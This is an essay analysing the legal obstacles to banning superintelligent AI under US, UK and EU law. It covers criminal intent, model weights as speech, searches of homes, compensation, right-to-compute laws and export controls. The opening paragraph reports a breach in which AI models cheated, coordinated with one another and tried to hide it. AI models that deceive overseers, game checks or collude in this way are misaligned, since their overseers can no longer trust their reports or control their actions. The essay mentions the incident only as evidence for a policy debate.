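The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no one can safely test for it, so a jury would have to infer what a system could do from smaller incidents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the bill's announcement mentioned the Hugging Face breach, in which the models tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The breach is evidence of planning and concealment, but overthrowing a government would require far more.

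A regulator could avoid much of this by publishing a list of forbidden models, as governments do with drugs. People could look up a file before running it. Adapted versions would still cause trouble, as do new drugs that differ slightly from banned ones. American law already covers drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, and in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which substance it was. A similar rule might work for people who share or run a listed model. It would be less useful against someone building a new one, because an agency can't list a model that doesn't exist yet.

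British courts also expect criminal law to be clear, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. At most, they could interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights law. Legislators would therefore have to get the definition of superintelligence right, and they have no settled one to copy. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal that Sobel supported, defined it partly by whether a system can "escape human oversight", a test that the September draft does not use.

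### Proving what someone knew

The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill does not specify what a defendant must have known or intended. When a criminal law leaves this out, American courts usually still accept that a mistake can be an excuse. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the police found a man with a rifle that had been altered to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. He said he had never known it to fire that way. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because many people innocently own guns and he faced up to ten years in prison.

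The reasoning applies at least as well to a person with an ordinary computer who faces 20 years in prison. A prosecutor would probably have to prove that the defendant knew the system had the forbidden abilities, or knew that somebody could easily add them. A prosecutor might be able to prove this against a company that had tested its model and recorded the results, but it would be much harder to prove against someone who downloaded a file and ran it.

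Sobel's bill makes conviction easier by including recklessness. If a person's work has materially improved a precursor skill, ControlAI's draft presumes there was a substantial risk. The court would then ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have taken more care. This protects amateurs a little, since a court would not expect a hobbyist to run the same tests as a large laboratory. Individuals would also have a defence under the draft if they could show they had no intention of contributing to an offence, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Someone who had no idea but took no precautions would fail the last requirement.

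If prosecutors must prove knowledge, many careless people will go free, but if carelessness is enough, people who experiment with AI agents may stop doing harmless work because they can't tell how a court would see it. Existing laws against hacking mostly avoid this problem because the prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did to somebody's network, not the model's abilities. However, those laws do little to stop a person from acquiring a dangerous model.

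### Code and weights as speech

A ban on publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the software on the internet counted as exporting it.

As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. They also ruled that the government's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the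 rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is more useful as precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that the government may regulate what code does under intermediate scrutiny, which means the restriction must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not limit speech much more than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court applied this standard to a program for unlocking DVDs and upheld an order against posting it.

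Free speech claims are harder to make for model weights than for source code. People can read source code and learn from it, but a list of billions of numbers means almost nothing to a human reader. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein used this difference in a 2024 Lawfare article to argue that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Defenders of open models can reply that researchers study weights to find out how models work, and that publishing them is a way of sharing scientific results. That argument is reasonable, but it would probably persuade courts to apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

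Two rulings in 2025 went against companies that raised First Amendment claims, but neither case concerned the publication of model weights, so they don't settle whether it is protected speech. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or close it in the United States raised First Amendment concerns, but upheld the law on national security grounds under intermediate scrutiny. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

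A government would therefore have a fair chance of defending in court a narrow ban on publishing a model that had failed tests for a serious danger. A rule requiring permission for every open model would be harder to defend, especially if it set no deadline for decisions and allowed no appeal to a court.

MIRI's proposed ban on publishing some AI research would be even harder to defend, because scientific papers are plainly speech. The nearest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

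### Homes and computer records

Even a valid ban would be hard to enforce without finding out what people do on their own machines. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect privacy to be one of the main obstacles at home. They ask who would do the checking, what information they would collect and how they would keep it secure. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, makes these questions sharper for a private home:

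| Case | What the court held | How well it fits AI at home |
|---|---|---|
| *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) | Housing inspectors need a warrant if a resident refuses to let them in, but can get one for a routine inspection of an area | Well, although searching a computer reveals far more than checking the wiring |
| *United States v. Karo* (1984) | Agents need a warrant to monitor a radio beeper inside a private home | Well, for a chip that reports to the government |
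| *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) | Police need a warrant to scan a home's heat with equipment the public does not generally use | Well, for finding computers by their heat |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Police generally need a warrant to get a week of location records from a phone company | Fairly well for detailed cloud logs, poorly for a record that someone bought a chip |
| *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) | Collecting a home's electricity readings every 15 minutes is a search, but a reasonable one for running a utility | Fairly well, although the court might have ruled differently if the city had been looking for crimes |

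To get a warrant, police need some reason to suspect a particular home. Electricity readings would rarely provide one, because an RTX 5090 graphics card uses up to 575 watts, less than many electric heaters, and can use a similar amount for a demanding game. Large data centres are easier to inspect in law as well as in practice. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections of some closely regulated businesses, but few judges would extend that exception to a private home.

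On-chip controls could in principle report without anyone entering the home, but *Karo* suggests that the government would still need a warrant to monitor the reports. Bernabei and colleagues would have the controls report only a few facts, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold, and not the training data. That would make a reporting rule easier to defend, but collecting a signal from every gaming computer in the country would still be a search of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

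Companies might also refuse to help. After a 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock an attacker's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the FBI paid someone else to unlock the phone before a court had settled whether the government could force Apple to help. That dispute concerned an old, general law. Congress could write a new law specifically for chips, much as a 1994 law required phone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. Police still need legal authority to listen to a call, and a chip law would probably need a similar safeguard.

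Requiring owners to declare their own hardware or models would cause another difficulty. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not convict a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. A register of forbidden models would have the same problem, though a register of lawful computers could avoid it.

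Sobel's bill shows how much enforcement power a government might give up to protect the home. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors enter a company's premises, examine its records and test its models, but not enter a place used mainly as a private dwelling. Police could still seek a warrant to search a home for evidence of a crime. The draft would also require large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of customers, and any supplier to report a suspected offence. Those records would help investigators find people who rent chips, but not people who bought a graphics card years ago.

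### Compensation for disabled property

If an authority disabled people's graphics cards, the owners would probably ask for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this covers movable goods as well as land, and ruled that the government could not make farmers hand over part of their raisin crop without paying for it.

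Owners would have a weaker case for compensation if the government left the cards in their homes and blocked only some uses. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government could ban people from selling eagle feathers they already owned without compensating them for the loss. The owners could still keep, display or give away the feathers. Similarly, someone whose card could no longer train AI could still use it for games.

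A government may not have to pay for dangerous property it destroys, either. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered the owners of red cedar trees to cut them down because the trees carried a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees. A government could argue that AI chips threaten other people in the same way. That argument would be strong for a machine running a known dangerous model but weak for millions of ordinary cards, since most of their owners would never run such a model.

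Compensating owners would be cheap for a few machines, but a general recall that paid $500 for each of 100 million cards would cost $50 billion. Sobel's bill avoids most of this cost because it requires courts to confiscate hardware and models, but only after a conviction, when the owner has little claim to compensation.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are instead making limits on computing harder to impose. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term covers hardware and software, including machine learning. Any restriction by state or local government must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

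This is close to the strictest test American courts use for constitutional rights, and much harder to pass than intermediate scrutiny. The Act gives examples of compelling interests, including protecting people from harmful deepfakes and requiring operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to plan for risks. Preventing a catastrophe is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, and a court would surely consider it important enough. The state would have more trouble showing that a particular restriction was necessary. For instance, if Montana required every owner of 40 gaming cards to register, it would have to explain why it could not watch only the people it suspected.

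The Act is weaker than its name suggests. It protects only lawful purposes, so the legislature could arguably avoid the test by making a purpose unlawful. It is also an ordinary law, so a later legislature could repeal it or make an exception. It cannot block a federal ban, because valid federal law overrides state law.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a version of Montana's Act for other states to copy. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025, and New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment. An amendment would protect people more firmly than Montana's Act because a legislature can't repeal an amendment by an ordinary vote. Either kind of law would mostly prevent the states that adopt it from adding their own limits on individuals, so limits would probably vary from state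 to state if Congress does nothing.

### European rules for individuals

The EU's AI Act avoids most of these disputes because its duties for people who use AI systems do not apply to purely personal, non-professional use. A person who downloads a model and adapts it at home, without supplying it to anyone else, has almost no obligations under the Act.

Publishing the result can change that, because the Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, whether they sell a model or give it away. But almost no hobbyist would use enough compute to reach the Commission's one-third threshold for modified models, and anyone who did would have duties only for the modification.

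The Act also has lighter rules for open-source models. A developer who publishes the weights under a free licence does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. A developer who breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined but not imprisoned.

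These rules are much less burdensome than either superintelligence bill, and a regulator can enforce them without entering anybody's home. But they are designed for dangers that come from companies that put large models on the market. If someone at home removed the safeguards from an open model and used it to plan an attack, the authorities would have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

### Enforcing a ban across borders

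A person can download a model from another country or rent chips there. Under ControlAI's draft, an offence counts as taking place in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps happens there. Someone in Leeds who directed a training run on rented chips in Iceland would probably be covered, but a developer in Iceland who published a forbidden model would not be covered, even if thousands of British people downloaded it.

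Prosecuting people abroad usually requires extradition, and most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. If Britain banned automated AI research and Iceland did not, Iceland would have no reason to hand over its researchers. Both bills therefore call for international agreements, which take a long time to negotiate. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American plans for international control of nuclear material and the speech that started serious talks, and another four before the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took effect. They also mention French officials who saw President Biden's executive order as a way to strengthen American dominance.

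Without an agreement, a government could try to stop its own citizens from downloading foreign models. In the United States, the closest speech case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Model weights are less obviously speech than pamphlets are, and a dangerous model may do more harm. Still, under *Lamont*, the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive foreign material.

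### The dispute over encryption exports

The US government has tried before to keep powerful software from spreading. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Foreign companies were also selling their own encryption, and a 1999 survey by researchers in Washington counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government largely gave up restricting published source code.

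Opponents of limits on open models often expect them to work out as US export controls on encryption did. Those controls inconvenienced American companies and law-abiding programmers, while anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it. Copies of model weights spread just as easily, and Chinese companies already publish some of the best open models.

Producing a frontier model is much harder than producing encryption software, though. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can produce a frontier model's weights without first paying for the training. A government that acts before publication has only a few developers to deal with, even if several are abroad. In the 1990s, banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to protect their customers, so the controls made many people less safe. Open models have defensive uses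 too, but a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than a secret message.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the export of the most advanced models' weights. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, except those whose weights were already public. This exemption avoided a fight over free speech, but it also let a developer escape the control by publishing a model's weights. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.
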